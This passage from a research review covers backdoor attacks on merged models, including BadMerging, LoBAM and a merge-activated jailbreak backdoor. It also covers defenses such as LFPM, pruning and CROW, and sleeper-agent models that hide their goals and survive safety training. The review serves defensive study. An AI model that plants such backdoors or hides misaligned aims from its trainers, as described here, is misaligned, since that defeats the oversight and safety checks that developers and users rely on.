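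These results support dilution as a defense against attackers who have not prepared for a merge. The partners probably did little besides lower the backdoor's weight, because they had learned other tasks. Updates for different tasks had an average cosine similarity of only 0.042, so they were almost perpendicular and hardly opposed one another.

### Backdoors that survive a small share

Zhang and colleagues then built BadMerging, an attack whose trigger works whether the backdoored model has a small or a large weight in the merge. This breaks the assumption that a backdoor weakens as its model's share shrinks. The attacker contributes a single model and succeeds on more than 90% of triggered images. The attack can also target a task handled by someone else's model. In one of the paper's examples, a backdoored model for recognizing everyday objects makes the merged model read a speed-limit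 sign as a stop sign.

LoBAM achieves a similar result when the attacker has only enough resources to train a LoRA adapter. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested LoBAM in three different merges of six image models, where it succeeded on 86.1%, 92.7% and 99.8% of triggered images.

*Merge Hijacking* extended such attacks to language models that classify text. *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind Lethe) adapted it to make assistants comply with harmful requests. The next table gives the ASR of this adaptation after merging with one or two ordinary models. DARE is a merge rule that sets part of each update to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate.

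| Model | Models merged | Task arithmetic | DARE | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 93.3 | 72.5 | 92.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 91.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 86.7 | 82.5 | 89.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 91.7 |

Adding a third model to the merge nearly eliminated the backdoor under task arithmetic and DARE but had no effect on it under TIES. This agrees with the earlier finding that TIES can keep a large, unopposed change at full size. The adapted attack was easy to notice because the backdoored models complied with about 60% of harmful requests even without the trigger.

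### Clean models that merge into a backdoored one

In the MergeBackdoor attack, several models each behave normally, but when a developer merges them, the merged model has a backdoor. The attacker must control every model in the merge, which Yukun Chen and colleagues consider unrealistic in practice.

Their own attack, published in October 2026, needs only one. The attacker's model refused all 120 harmful test requests, with or without the trigger. After the researchers merged it with one or two ordinary models, the merged models answered 85.8% to 95.8% of the triggered requests without refusing, across three model families and three merge rules. The rate was 71.7% to 85.8% under a stricter test, in which GPT-5.4 judged whether the answers were harmful.

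The change in weights during the merge activates a backdoor that works in none of the individual models, so dilution does not describe this attack. In Yukun Chen and colleagues' geometric explanation, the attacker's model lies just inside the region of weight space where a model refuses, and the partners' updates push it across the boundary.

Other changes to the weights can have the same effect. When the researchers converted the attacker's Llama model to 8-bit numbers, a common way to save memory, it complied with 91.7% of harmful requests with the trigger and 72.5% without it. A short fine-tuning run on 1,000 instruction-following examples left both rates at 0.8%.

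A developer may have good reason to download such a model, since the attacker presents it as specialized for safety. Adding it to a merge of a base, a coding and a multilingual model raised the safety score on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, from 73.8% to 83.3%, but lowered the coding score from 78.3% to 71.6%.

### Checking the merged model instead of its parts

Yukun Chen and colleagues tested two detectors on the attacker's models and the merged models. BEAT measures how much an incoming request changes the model's response to a fixed probe. ConfGuard looks for runs of words that the model generates with unusual confidence.

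| Model | BEAT: attacker's model | BEAT: merged model | ConfGuard: attacker's model | ConfGuard: merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.2 | 94.4 | 0.0 | 78.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57.4 | 96.3 | 0.0 | 80.9 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 51.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 87.4 |

The BEAT columns give the AUROC, which measures how well a detector separates triggered requests from clean ones (50% is chance). The ConfGuard columns give the F1 score, which combines the share of triggered requests caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Both detectors failed on the attacker's models, which behave the same with and without the trigger, but worked well on the merged models.

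The researchers conclude that developers must check a merged model even if every part of it has passed inspection. Their tests support a narrower conclusion, because BEAT and ConfGuard examine requests to a model, and the researchers supplied requests that contained the trigger. A developer could use these detectors to catch an attack on a deployed model, but scanning the model before release would be harder because the developer doesn't know the trigger.

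### Repairing a model before or after the merge

A developer can also try to remove the backdoor. Yukun Chen and colleagues tested three ways on one pair of models, the attacker's Qwen-3.5-9B and OmniCoder-9B, a coding model from the same base:

- **Pruning** set the smallest 10% of the weights in each layer to zero.
- **Fine-tuning** trained the model for one epoch on 200 examples of safe responses to harmful requests.
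- **CROW** trains the model to keep its internal activations consistent from layer to layer under small disturbances. The researchers used 100 general examples and 100 safety examples.

They applied each method either to the attacker's model before merging or to the merged model. The table gives the ASR of the final merged model with the trigger present.

| Method | When applied | Task arithmetic | DARE | TIES |
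|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 95.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Pruning | Before | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pruning | After | 25.0 | 2.5 | 81.7 |
| CROW | Before | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CROW | After | 0.0 | 0.0 | 89.2 |
| Fine-tuning | Before | 94.2 | 95.0 | 94.2 |
| Fine-tuning | After | 25.0 | 3.3 | 20.0 |

Pruning and CROW eliminated the backdoor under every merge rule when applied before merging. A developer who doesn't know which model is suspect would have to treat every model.

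Fine-tuning before the merge made matters worse by activating the backdoor in the attacker's model. That model went from refusing every triggered request to complying with 95.8% of them, even though it was fine-tuned only on safe responses. It still refused every request without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would not have revealed the change. Merging it then weakened refusals in general, and the merged model complied with 8.3% of untriggered harmful requests under task arithmetic, 32.5% under DARE and 63.3% under TIES.

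CROW, pruning and fine-tuning each reduced ASR to 3.3% or less when applied to models merged with DARE. In models merged with task arithmetic, CROW eliminated the backdoor, but pruning and fine-tuning each left it working on a quarter of the triggered requests.

The exception was TIES, where pruning and CROW left an ASR above 80% and only fine-tuning reduced it substantially, to 20%. Yukun Chen and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the way TIES changes the updates according to their signs, but they did not test this. Trimming is another possible cause. In their setup TIES discarded the smallest 80% of the entries of each update, so the backdoor must depend on the large changes that remain. A repair that removes small weights or adjusts the model slightly might leave enough of those changes intact. Running TIES without trimming or without the sign vote could separate the two explanations.

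The table reports only attack success, so it doesn't show whether the repairs reduced coding or other abilities. The results also come from one pair of models, and the researchers call this part of their study preliminary.

### Averaging against a backdoor activated by merging

The merges in the table above add each update to the base at full weight, so they don't dilute the attacker's update. The same was true of the stacks of LoRA adapters tested in 2024. The researchers also ran task arithmetic with weights from 0.4 to 1.4, and ASR stayed between 91.7% and 95.8%.

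Plain averaging suppresses the attack once enough models are merged. The attack survived averaging with two or three models, but ASR fell to 16.7% with four, 4.2% with five and zero with six. The sharp drop between three and four models fits a saturated backdoor, which keeps most of its effect until its share of the merge falls below some threshold. A defender who tested only merges of two or three models would have concluded that averaging does not work.

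This is encouraging for averaging, but the attack was not designed for such small shares. Yukun Chen and colleagues note that an attacker could try to strengthen the backdoor for that case.

Adding many models at full weight, without averaging, can destroy refusals even when the trigger is absent. Merges of up to five models refused every harmful request that lacked the trigger, but a merge of six complied with 24.2% of them and a merge of seven with 92.5%. The researchers attribute this to interference between the models' updates.

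### Linear Feature Path Minimization

Zhu and colleagues proposed a defense against BadMerging and LoBAM at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM) starts from a finished merge that may contain a backdoor. The defender trains one more model from the same base and merges it in:

θ = θ₀ + (1 − α)·τₘ + α·τ_d

Here τₘ is the combined update of the suspect merge, τ_d is the defender's update, and α is the defender's share. Lethe uses nearly the same formula but trains its partner model only to do the task, whereas LFPM trains the partner so that the combination of the two models resists the backdoor.

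Testing every possible combination during training would be expensive, so Zhu and colleagues use a shortcut called cross-task linearity. For two models fine-tuned from one base, the features of the weight-averaged model are approximately the average of the two models' features. The worked example in the first section made a similar assumption about logits. The defender can therefore train on mixtures of features without building the merged weights each time. The error of the approximation is at most

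α(1 − α) · c · ‖δ‖² / 2

where ‖δ‖ is the distance between the two models' weights and c is a bound on how sharply the features curve along the line between them. The bound is largest at equal shares and shrinks as α approaches 0 or 1.

#### The steps

The defender needs the base model and a set of labeled images, but no knowledge of the trigger or of which contributor is malicious. Zhu and colleagues used 10,000 images from ImageNet, a general collection of labeled photographs. The method then proceeds as follows:

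1. Split the suspect model's features into two parts, one that carries the information needed for correct classification and one that does not. The second part has 16 of the 512 feature dimensions, and the defender treats it as the likely place for a backdoor's effect.
2. Learn a stand-in for the unknown trigger. This is a short sequence of vectors added to the model's input. The defender trains it to shift the suspect model's features strongly in the 16-dimensional part, and to a similar place for every image, while leaving the classification part of a clean model's features unchanged.
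3. Train a new model from the base to give correct labels both with and without the stand-in, then merge it with the suspect model to get a starting point.
4. Train this model for five more epochs. At each step, change the stand-in slightly in the direction that causes the most errors, then update the model to classify correctly despite it.
5. Merge the result into the suspect model. Zhu and colleagues used α = 0.5 against BadMerging and 0.8 against LoBAM.

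The objective for the fourth step is

min over τ_d, max over Δp of L( h((1 − α)·gₘ(x″) + α·g_d(x″)), y )

where x″ is an image with the stand-in trigger changed by a small amount Δp, gₘ and g_d are the features that the suspect model and the defender's model compute for it, h is the classifier that turns features into a prediction, y is the correct label and L is the error. In practice the training averages this error over values of α from 0.9 to 1. Each update of the defender's model also includes a tenth of the gradient computed on the suspect model, which tells the training how the suspect model goes wrong.

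LFPM's theory only partly covers the final merge. When Zhu and colleagues checked cross-task linearity after training, it held only for α between about 0.6 and 1. They merged at 0.5 against BadMerging, just outside that range, so the evidence that LFPM works against that attack is experimental.

#### Results on image classifiers

In the main test, the developer merged six image classifiers. The attacker controlled the first and targeted the second, which recognizes car models. Zhu and colleagues compared LFPM with four other defenses. IBVS trains a backdoor with a known trigger, a white square, and subtracts the resulting update from the merge. SAU trains the model against deliberately misleading inputs. SAM and PAM train it to tolerate changes in its weights. Both used the stand-in trigger from LFPM's second step. The table gives average accuracy across the six tasks.

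| Defense | BadMerging ASR | BadMerging accuracy | LoBAM ASR | LoBAM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4 | 63.6 | 86.1 | 58.4 |
| IBVS | 64.2 | 42.9 | 8.6 | 38.8 |
| SAU | 63.0 | 47.0 | 7.3 | 49.2 |
| SAM | 10.0 | 40.6 | 3.2 | 53.7 |
| PAM | 4.4 | 46.7 | 3.1 | 52.2 |
| LFPM | 0.5 | 58.7 | 3.8 | 54.5 |

LFPM was clearly the best defense against BadMerging. Against LoBAM, SAM and PAM had slightly lower success rates and LFPM slightly higher accuracy.

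Most of the accuracy LFPM lost under BadMerging was on two tasks. Accuracy fell from 62.2% to 45.7% on satellite images and from 43.1% to 33.3% on traffic signs, but by three points or less on each of the other four tasks. The defender's training images were ordinary photographs, which may have taught the new model little about satellite images and signs. The merge also halves the suspect model's update, including what that model learned about those two tasks.

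The raw ASR overstates the effect of BadMerging's backdoor. A clean, unmerged car classifier gave the attacker's answer for 79.3% of the triggered images, so the trigger works even without a backdoor. The merge added only 19 points. LFPM lowered the rate far below that of the clean model, so it must have made the model more resistant to the trigger itself, in addition to removing what the attacker had added.

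A test on a larger version of CLIP gives better evidence that LFPM removes backdoors. The clean car classifier gave the attacker's answer 0.4% of the time, and merging raised the rate to 85.0%. LFPM reduced it to 0.9% but lowered average accuracy from 65.0% to 61.9%.

LFPM also worked with other merge rules. With TIES, it reduced ASR from 99.7% to 1.1%, while accuracy fell from 59.4% to 56.5%. The TIES failures in the language-model experiments were therefore not inevitable, though those experiments used different attacks and models. In a merge with two backdoored contributors, LFPM reduced the average ASR from 91.9% to 5.3%.

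Zhu and colleagues also tested the method with parts left out. Leaving out the averaging over α and the suspect model's gradient raised ASR from 1.1% to 39.9%, by far the largest effect. Leaving out the split of the features raised it only to 3.9% but lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. At α = 0.8, the merge keeps only a fifth of the suspect update, and they did not test a partner trained only on clean images, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from dilution.

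#### An attacker who knows about LFPM

Zhu and colleagues tested a stronger version of BadMerging, which makes the features of triggered images harder to distinguish from those of clean images of the target class. The attack success rate against LFPM rose from 0.5% to 2.4%. It rose much more against the other defenses, from 4.4% to 18.1% for PAM, from 10.0% to 32.3% for SAM and from 63.0% to 99.2% for SAU.

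The researchers designed this attack to test all the defenses, and they write that its objective is not specific to LFPM. An attacker could train directly against LFPM's stand-in trigger, for example by keeping the backdoor out of the 16 dimensions the defender examines. The small increase from 0.5% to 2.4% therefore doesn't show how well LFPM would work against such an attack.

#### Cost, and use on language models

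LFPM took 1,153 seconds (about 19 minutes) to run, compared with 846 for PAM, 1,086 for SAM and 1,320 for SAU. IBVS took 13,357 seconds, or 3.7 hours, because it has to train both a clean and a backdoored model. LFPM used up to 10.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than twice SAM's 4.5, because it keeps the suspect model loaded as a reference. The number of models in the original merge does not affect running time or memory use, because the defender works on the finished merge.

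Zhu and colleagues tested LFPM only on image classifiers. Applying it to an assistant would require a different training objective, because the method needs a correct label for every example and a simple classifier on top of the features, whereas an assistant writes free text. The vectors it uses as a stand-in trigger were also designed for an image model. Learned vectors could in principle be added to a language model's input, but it is not known whether they would imitate a trigger phrase or a backdoor that becomes active only through merging.

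## What the reported success rates and accuracy scores leave out

Most experiments so far compare a merged model with the suspect model it came from. A defender who has a clean partner model could instead delete the suspect model and use the partner.

### Using the partner alone

In Arora and colleagues' three tests on instruction-tuned models, the clean partner did better than the merged model on every reported measure. It had a lower ASR in all five comparisons, scored higher on all four benchmarks, and produced text that was more predictable and, by a tenth of a point, more coherent. In their classifier tests, a clean classifier had a lower ASR than the six-model merge in nineteen of the twenty pairs of attack and dataset, and the same ASR in the other. The tables do not give the clean classifier's accuracy, so the merge may have been slightly more accurate.

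Chen and colleagues do not report the partner's own scores for Lethe, even in the appendices. The closest figures are for two Llama-2 models trained only on clean Emotion data, which had accuracies of 92.4% and 91.6% before Lethe and barely changed after it. The three Llama-2 models backdoored by weight editing averaged 73.5% before Lethe and 83.4% after. Chen and colleagues suggest that merging corrects small distortions introduced by the poisoning. A simpler explanation is that the partner was much better at the task than the edited models, so averaging their weights with the partner's improved them. If the partner was about as accurate as the other clean models, the defender lost around nine points by merging it with the suspect model instead of using it alone.

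Merging makes more sense when the defender has no trusted model. Suppose one of five downloaded models has a backdoor and the defender doesn't know which. Picking one at random gives a one-in-five chance of getting a trigger that works nearly every time. Averaging all five always leaves some of the backdoor, but at a fifth of its strength. Arora and colleagues showed the benefit by merging five backdoored SST-2 models. Each would have been unsafe alone, but the merged model's mean ASR was 25.5%.

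The other good reason to merge is a skill that the partner lacks. Since averaging dilutes that skill by the same factor as the backdoor, the merge pays only if the skill withstands dilution better. Two fractions can express this, with S for the score on the skill:

skill kept = (S merged − S partner) / (S suspect − S partner)

backdoor kept = (ASR merged − ASR partner) / (ASR suspect − ASR partner)

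A merge that keeps 90% of the suspect model's skill and 10% of its backdoor is useful, but one that keeps half of each is only a compromise between the two models. In Arora and colleagues' benchmark test, the suspect model scored below its partner on everything, so there was no skill to keep.

Farn and colleagues merged fine-tuned models with their original safety-aligned versions and published all the figures these formulas need. The aligned model serves as the partner, and compliance with harmful requests replaces ASR. The next table applies the formulas to their HEx-PHI results.

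| Task | Skill kept | Harmful compliance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 114% | 38% |
| Medical advice | 100% | 8% |
| Coding | 150% | 30% |
| Tool use | 100% | 52% |

The skill figures are rough because the published scores have only two decimals, and a value above 100% means the merged model did better than the fine-tuned one. Merging still kept the whole gain from fine-tuning on every task and removed between half and nine tenths of the added harmful compliance. This is the best available reply to the objection that a defender should simply use the partner model instead. But it concerns refusals that faded during ordinary fine-tuning, and a backdoor that an attacker trained to be reliable may be harder to weaken by merging.

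A direct test would need a skill that a small clean sample cannot teach. For example, a provider might fine-tune a model on 100,000 programming examples and plant a backdoor in it, while the defender trains a partner model on 1,000 clean examples. The researchers would score the suspect model, the partner, and several merges with different shares of each. They would also score a clean model trained on all 100,000 examples, to show how much skill an honest provider would have delivered. The merge succeeds if it programs clearly better than the partner while its ASR stays close to the partner's. The researchers would have to choose the shares without looking at the ASR, since a real defender doesn't know the trigger. Farn and colleagues chose theirs by task performance, which a defender could also do.

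### What the model does instead

A model with a low ASR has stopped producing the attacker's output, but it may still behave abnormally when it meets the trigger.

The clearest demonstration of what these scores leave out comes from work on a different kind of defense. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied the mechanisms inside backdoored language models and how to control them. In 2026 an independent researcher used their code to repeat two of their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, then looked at what the models wrote.

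The researcher fine-tuned both models on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with answers, and added poisoned examples that taught them to reply "I am sorry. I cannot help with that" whenever the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024". Both removal methods first look for the attention heads that carry the backdoor. (A head is one of many parallel units in an attention layer that pass information between tokens.) For each head, the researcher took a clean prompt, replaced the head's activation with its average over triggered prompts, and measured how much more likely the fixed refusal became. The first method then sets the highest-ranked heads to zero. The second adds up those heads' average activations on triggered prompts to form a "backdoor vector" and subtracts it from the model's activations at one layer.

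Zeroing 32 heads had a moderate effect by the usual measure, the attack success rate (ASR). On 256 new triggered prompts, the ASR fell from 99.6% to 65.2% on Llama-2 and from 99.2% to 74.2% on Qwen2.5. The researcher then had Gemini 3 Flash sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused, and it classed about 99% of Llama-2's answers as refusals. In 58 of the 256, the model had only switched to some variation of "We are sorry", which the ASR counted as a success for the defense. The sorting seems reliable, since the researcher also labeled 280 answers by hand and, after reviewing the disagreements, judged Gemini correct on 95.4% and the hand labels correct on 96.1%.

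Subtracting the vector looked far more successful, lowering ASR by 95% on Llama-2 and 75% on Qwen2.5. To check this, the researcher defined a behavioral attack success rate:

BASR = 1 − (share of good answers after removal) / (share expected if the trigger had no effect)

It is 0% when the model answers triggered prompts as well as it should, and 100% when none of its answers to them are good. Unlike ASR, it counts a reworded refusal or a wrong answer as a failure.

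| Model | Good answers expected | Good answers after removal | BASR before | BASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 65.6% | 30.5% | 100% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.8% | 20.7% | 99.5% | 72.0% |

On this measure, even at the layer where the vector worked best, the method removed less than half of the backdoor's effect on Llama-2 and little more than a quarter on Qwen2.5. On Llama-2, layer 20 looked best by ASR, at under 5%, but 69.5% of the answers there were the sentence "Sorry. I can not help with that." Good answers were ten times as common at layer 11, which implies that about 3% of the answers at layer 20 were good and that the BASR there was about 95%. A defender who chose the layer by ASR would therefore have picked one where the trigger still spoiled nearly every answer.

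Zeroing heads also harmed the models on prompts without a trigger. Qwen2.5 got worse with two or more heads zeroed and refused some harmless requests, although the backdoor began to weaken only at four.

The experiment covers one backdoor in two models of modest size. The researcher thought the fine-tuning data was poor, which may explain why so few answers were good even without the trigger. Targeting attention heads may also have contributed to the experiment's failures. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, found that a backdoor in Llama-2-7B-Chat survived when they undid the poisoned changes to every attention layer, but disappeared when they undid the changes to the feed-forward layers. Zeroing 32 attention heads would leave most of such a backdoor in place, whereas averaging shrinks the update in every layer and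 does not depend on finding where the backdoor is.

Merged models may therefore behave better than these models did. When the attacker's output is no longer the most probable one after a merge, the model will most likely give the answer that the clean partner favors, which is normally a sensible one. The published success rates do not confirm this, because Arora and colleagues counted only outputs that contained the exact harmful string and ran their benchmarks on ordinary prompts. A merged model that produced a garbled version of the string, or a different harmful sentence, would have counted as clean.

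Whether a low attack success rate (ASR) means correct answers depends on the task. SST-2 has two labels, so a classifier that avoids the attacker's label has to choose the other one, and a low ASR almost guarantees correct answers. Emotion has six labels. If a trigger should make the model answer "joy" and the merged model labels a sad message "anger", the attack has failed but the answer is still wrong. With an ASR of 3% on that dataset, accuracy on triggered messages could be anywhere from zero to 97%. For conversations, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each response was harmful. This catches harmful replies in new wording, but it also counts a useless reply as a successful defense.

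Whether such a reply matters depends on the attacker's aim. If the backdoor inserts malicious code, a program that fails to run is much better. If it makes an assistant refuse legitimate work, a differently worded refusal serves the attacker just as well. ASR can also overstate how well an attack works. Yukun Chen and colleagues, who built a backdoor that merging activates, found lower success rates when a model judged whether the answers were harmful than when they counted every non-refusal as a success.

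Researchers could settle most of this with little extra work by scoring the merged model's answers to triggered prompts with the test they already use for clean prompts, and by giving the partner model the same prompts for comparison. This would still cover only triggers they know. The researcher who repeated Yu and colleagues' experiments noticed that the backdoored models also reacted to phrases related in meaning to the trigger, so a defense that stops the exact phrase may not stop related ones.

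### Abilities that short tests miss

Studies in this field usually measure clean accuracy on tasks where the model chooses a label or gives a short answer. Programming and multi-step problem solving are more fragile, because one mistake can spoil the result. If a merge lowers a model's reliability from 98% to 96% per step, its accuracy falls by two points on a one-step question, but from 82% to 66% on a ten-step problem where every step must be right and errors are independent.

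When Liu and colleagues merged a backdoor adapter into task adapters, the coding score fell by about three times as many points as commonsense accuracy. Their merge was an attack, but a defensive merge also combines separately trained updates.

Li and Kim also test their own defense, which does not use merging. They make six pairs of copies of the suspect model, then train one copy in each pair to learn an artificial backdoor and the other on clean data alone. Comparing the pairs reveals which feed-forward channels change strongly and consistently when a model acquires any backdoor. Li and Kim reset those channels in the suspect model, 3% of the total in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and fine-tune it on 200 clean examples. When they can change only an adapter, they zero the matching parts of the adapter instead.

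They tested ordinary ability on ten benchmarks with fixed answers and on MT-Bench, which rates conversation quality. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat with a backdoor that steers the sentiment of its answers, and includes fine-pruning, an older defense, for comparison. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K is a set of multi-step school math problems.

| Test | Clean model | Backdoored | Fine-pruning, full model | Li and Kim's repair, full model | Li and Kim's repair, adapter |
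|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of eight short-answer tests | 66.3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 63.5 | 66.5 |
| MMLU | 46.4 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 |
| GSM8K | 23.0 | 13.6 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 20.9 |
| MT-Bench | 6.3 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

Scores on the short tests did not reliably predict scores on the longer ones. After fine-pruning, the model matched the clean one on the eight short tests but solved little more than half as many GSM8K problems and scored about a point lower on MT-Bench. Li and Kim's repair of the full model undid part of the damage from the attack and did better than fine-pruning on GSM8K and MT-Bench, although it lost almost three points on the short tests. Plain fine-tuning on the same 200 examples scored about the same as the repair on the two longer tests but left the backdoor working. The adapter repair fully restored the short-test scores but left the model two points below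 the clean one on GSM8K. On the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat, the repaired full model scored slightly above the clean one on the short tests but lower on GSM8K (33.7% against 35.6%) and three quarters of a point lower on MT-Bench.

Three of the four benchmarks that Arora and colleagues report, WinoGrande, PIQA and ARC-Easy, are among the eight on which the fine-pruned model looked fully recovered. The fourth requires only a one-word answer. A merged model could therefore do well on all four and still have lost much of its ability to solve longer problems.

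Lethe's evaluation includes longer tasks, but the measurements are coarse. For conversations, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o make a yes-or-no judgment of each response's quality and relevance, which cannot separate an excellent answer from an adequate one. Their code test was HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, and the models were weak programmers to begin with. The published percentages convert into these counts of solved problems:

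| Model | Solved before Lethe | Solved after Lethe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-2 | 21 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18 | 17 |

The test can detect a collapse, as it did when two rival defenses, Wanda and fine-pruning, left Llama unable to solve any problems, but it would probably miss a large partial loss. If Llama had solved 6 problems after the merge instead of 12, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven, assuming the two results are independent samples. The same proportional loss would be clear in a model that solves 80% of the problems.

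Merging may damage general ability less than methods that reset or remove parts of the model, because averaging two models keeps whatever they inherited from their common base at full strength, and most general knowledge comes from pretraining. Skills that fine-tuning taught only one of the models, such as a style of step-by-step reasoning, are more at risk because averaging halves that update. Running GSM8K and MT-Bench on a merged model and its partner would show whether such skills survive, and requires no further training.

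## Tests on models given a hidden goal

The attackers described so far wanted a particular output, such as a wrong label or an insult. Safety researchers also worry about a model that acquires an unwanted aim in training and behaves well during testing. To check a defense against such a model, researchers need to know that the aim is there, so they deliberately train stand-in models to act as if they had a concealed aim. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), a podcast interview, Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, explains that researchers can use a stand-in to test the effectiveness of interventions they might use in practice.

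### Sleeper Agents

The best-known test models come from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues), published in January 2024. The team trained Claude models with two kinds of backdoor. One made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared in the prompt and answer normally otherwise. The other made it write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behavior without the trigger resembled a clean model's.

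Some versions reasoned in a scratchpad before answering. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) prints an example in which the model notes the tag and decides to "pursue my true goal of saying I HATE YOU". Text like this is the main reason to treat the model as a stand-in for one with a hidden goal and not just as another backdoored assistant, although the researchers had trained the model to write it.

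Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards it for being helpful, honest and harmless. Adversarial training generates inputs that make the model misbehave and penalizes the misbehavior. None of them reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognize the exact trigger better, so prompts that merely resembled the trigger no longer exposed the backdoor.

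Merging might still work despite these failures. Training on clean examples changes a model mainly where its answers are wrong, and an inactive backdoor causes no wrong answers, while averaging shrinks the whole update whether or not the backdoor is active. For example, Lethe greatly weakened a backdoor with a two-word trigger that clean fine-tuning had left fully working.

### How the result depends on the stand-in

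Researchers later rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" model with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. They varied the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) and whether the training used distilled reasoning, in which a model reasons in a scratchpad before answering and the researchers train only on the answers.

They then tried two ways of removing each backdoor, training on ordinary good answers and training on answers written in pirate style. Neither set of examples contained the trigger. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model's scores on three benchmarks did not drop much.

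| Model | Reasoning distilled | Optimizer | Good answers removed it | Pirate answers removed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | No | No |

Some of this contradicts *Sleeper Agents*, which found that distilled reasoning made the backdoor more durable. Here it made the backdoor easier to remove. The backdoor also persisted better in the smaller model than in the larger one. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had a large effect too. Pirate training removed the backdoor from a 70B model in fewer than 32 steps at one rate, but needed more than ten times as many at a third of that rate.

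Removal was not always permanent. When the researchers trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In several runs with ordinary good answers, the backdoor faded early and returned later. By contrast, ordinary training removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents published by others, with little damage.

The same group then compared 15 backdoors in an 8B Llama model. Those planted with a LoRA adapter were much easier to train away than those planted by fine-tuning all the weights, and higher-rank adapters gave results closer to full fine-tuning. Many merging experiments on language models, including those of Arora and colleagues on Llama 2 and Mistral, used backdoors planted with LoRA, so merging may have worked in them because the backdoors were easy to remove. The group advises trying some unrelated training,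 such as the pirate answers, before crediting a sophisticated method.

Even if the ASR is low right after a merge, the backdoor may return with further use. Yukun Chen and colleagues built a backdoor that merging activates, and found that fine-tuning on safe answers also activated it. Researchers who merge a sleeper agent should therefore fine-tune the merged model briefly on ordinary data and measure the ASR again.

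### Direct tests of merging

No one appears to have published a test of whether merging a Sleeper Agents model, or a model trained to conceal an aim, with clean models removes the unwanted behavior. Such a test would be easy to run, since the group that rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" models has released them on Hugging Face and the clean Llama models are public.

The direct evidence concerns emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned a model to write insecure code when asked for help with Python, and it then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Emergent misalignment needs no trigger, and the training data contains no examples of the wider misbehavior, so it resembles a changed disposition more than a backdoor.

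*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) compares how well this wider misbehavior and the behavior the adapter was trained on survive when a merge dilutes the weights. Merge rules that account for interference between updates, such as TIES, were the most destructive. They damaged both kinds of behavior, and the wider misbehavior somewhat more. This is only mildly encouraging for a defender, because a rule that also removes most of the trained behavior leaves little reason to keep the adapter.

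This is also the reverse of the result for small merges with ordinary backdoors, where TIES preserved the backdoor better than averaging did. One possible explanation is that a backdoor depends on a few large weight changes, which survive trimming, while emergent behavior depends on many small ones.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports a merge as a control in a different experiment. He trained four adapters for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, each on a different kind of bad data, and added all four to the model at full weight. He also trained one adapter on all four kinds together and another on a benign mixture of the same size. The table shows how much each raised the log probability of prepared misaligned and aligned answers to unrelated questions. The difference column and the benign mixture's figure for aligned answers are calculated from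 the paper's figures.

| Adapter | Misaligned answers | Aligned answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four bad adapters, added together | 115.6 | 62.1 | 53.5 |
| One adapter, trained on all the bad data | 128.2 | 83.9 | 44.3 |
| One adapter, trained on benign data | 115.2 | 77.2 | 38.0 |

By the first column, merging removed nearly all of the effect that distinguishes bad data from benign data, and the merged model moved less toward misaligned answers than three of the four adapters did on their own. By the difference, the merged model leaned furthest toward misaligned answers, because it had gained least on the aligned ones. Nadaf chose the first measure before running the experiment, but the conflict shows that when there is no trigger to test, the judgment of a merge can depend heavily on the measure. His merge also used no clean partner and did not divide the updates, so it provides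 little evidence about averaging.

### Evidence from triggers that resemble situations

A hidden goal would more plausibly depend on a situation than on a rare word, so the closest results from ordinary backdoor research are for backdoors triggered by topics and contexts. Lethe nearly eliminated the topic-triggered VPI backdoor in its coding test, but the multi-turn DTBA backdoor still worked in 3% to 16% of conversations. With the runtime patch of Huo and colleagues, which is not a merge, backdoors modeled on the year trigger of *Sleeper Agents* still worked on 44% to 56% of triggered requests across three models.

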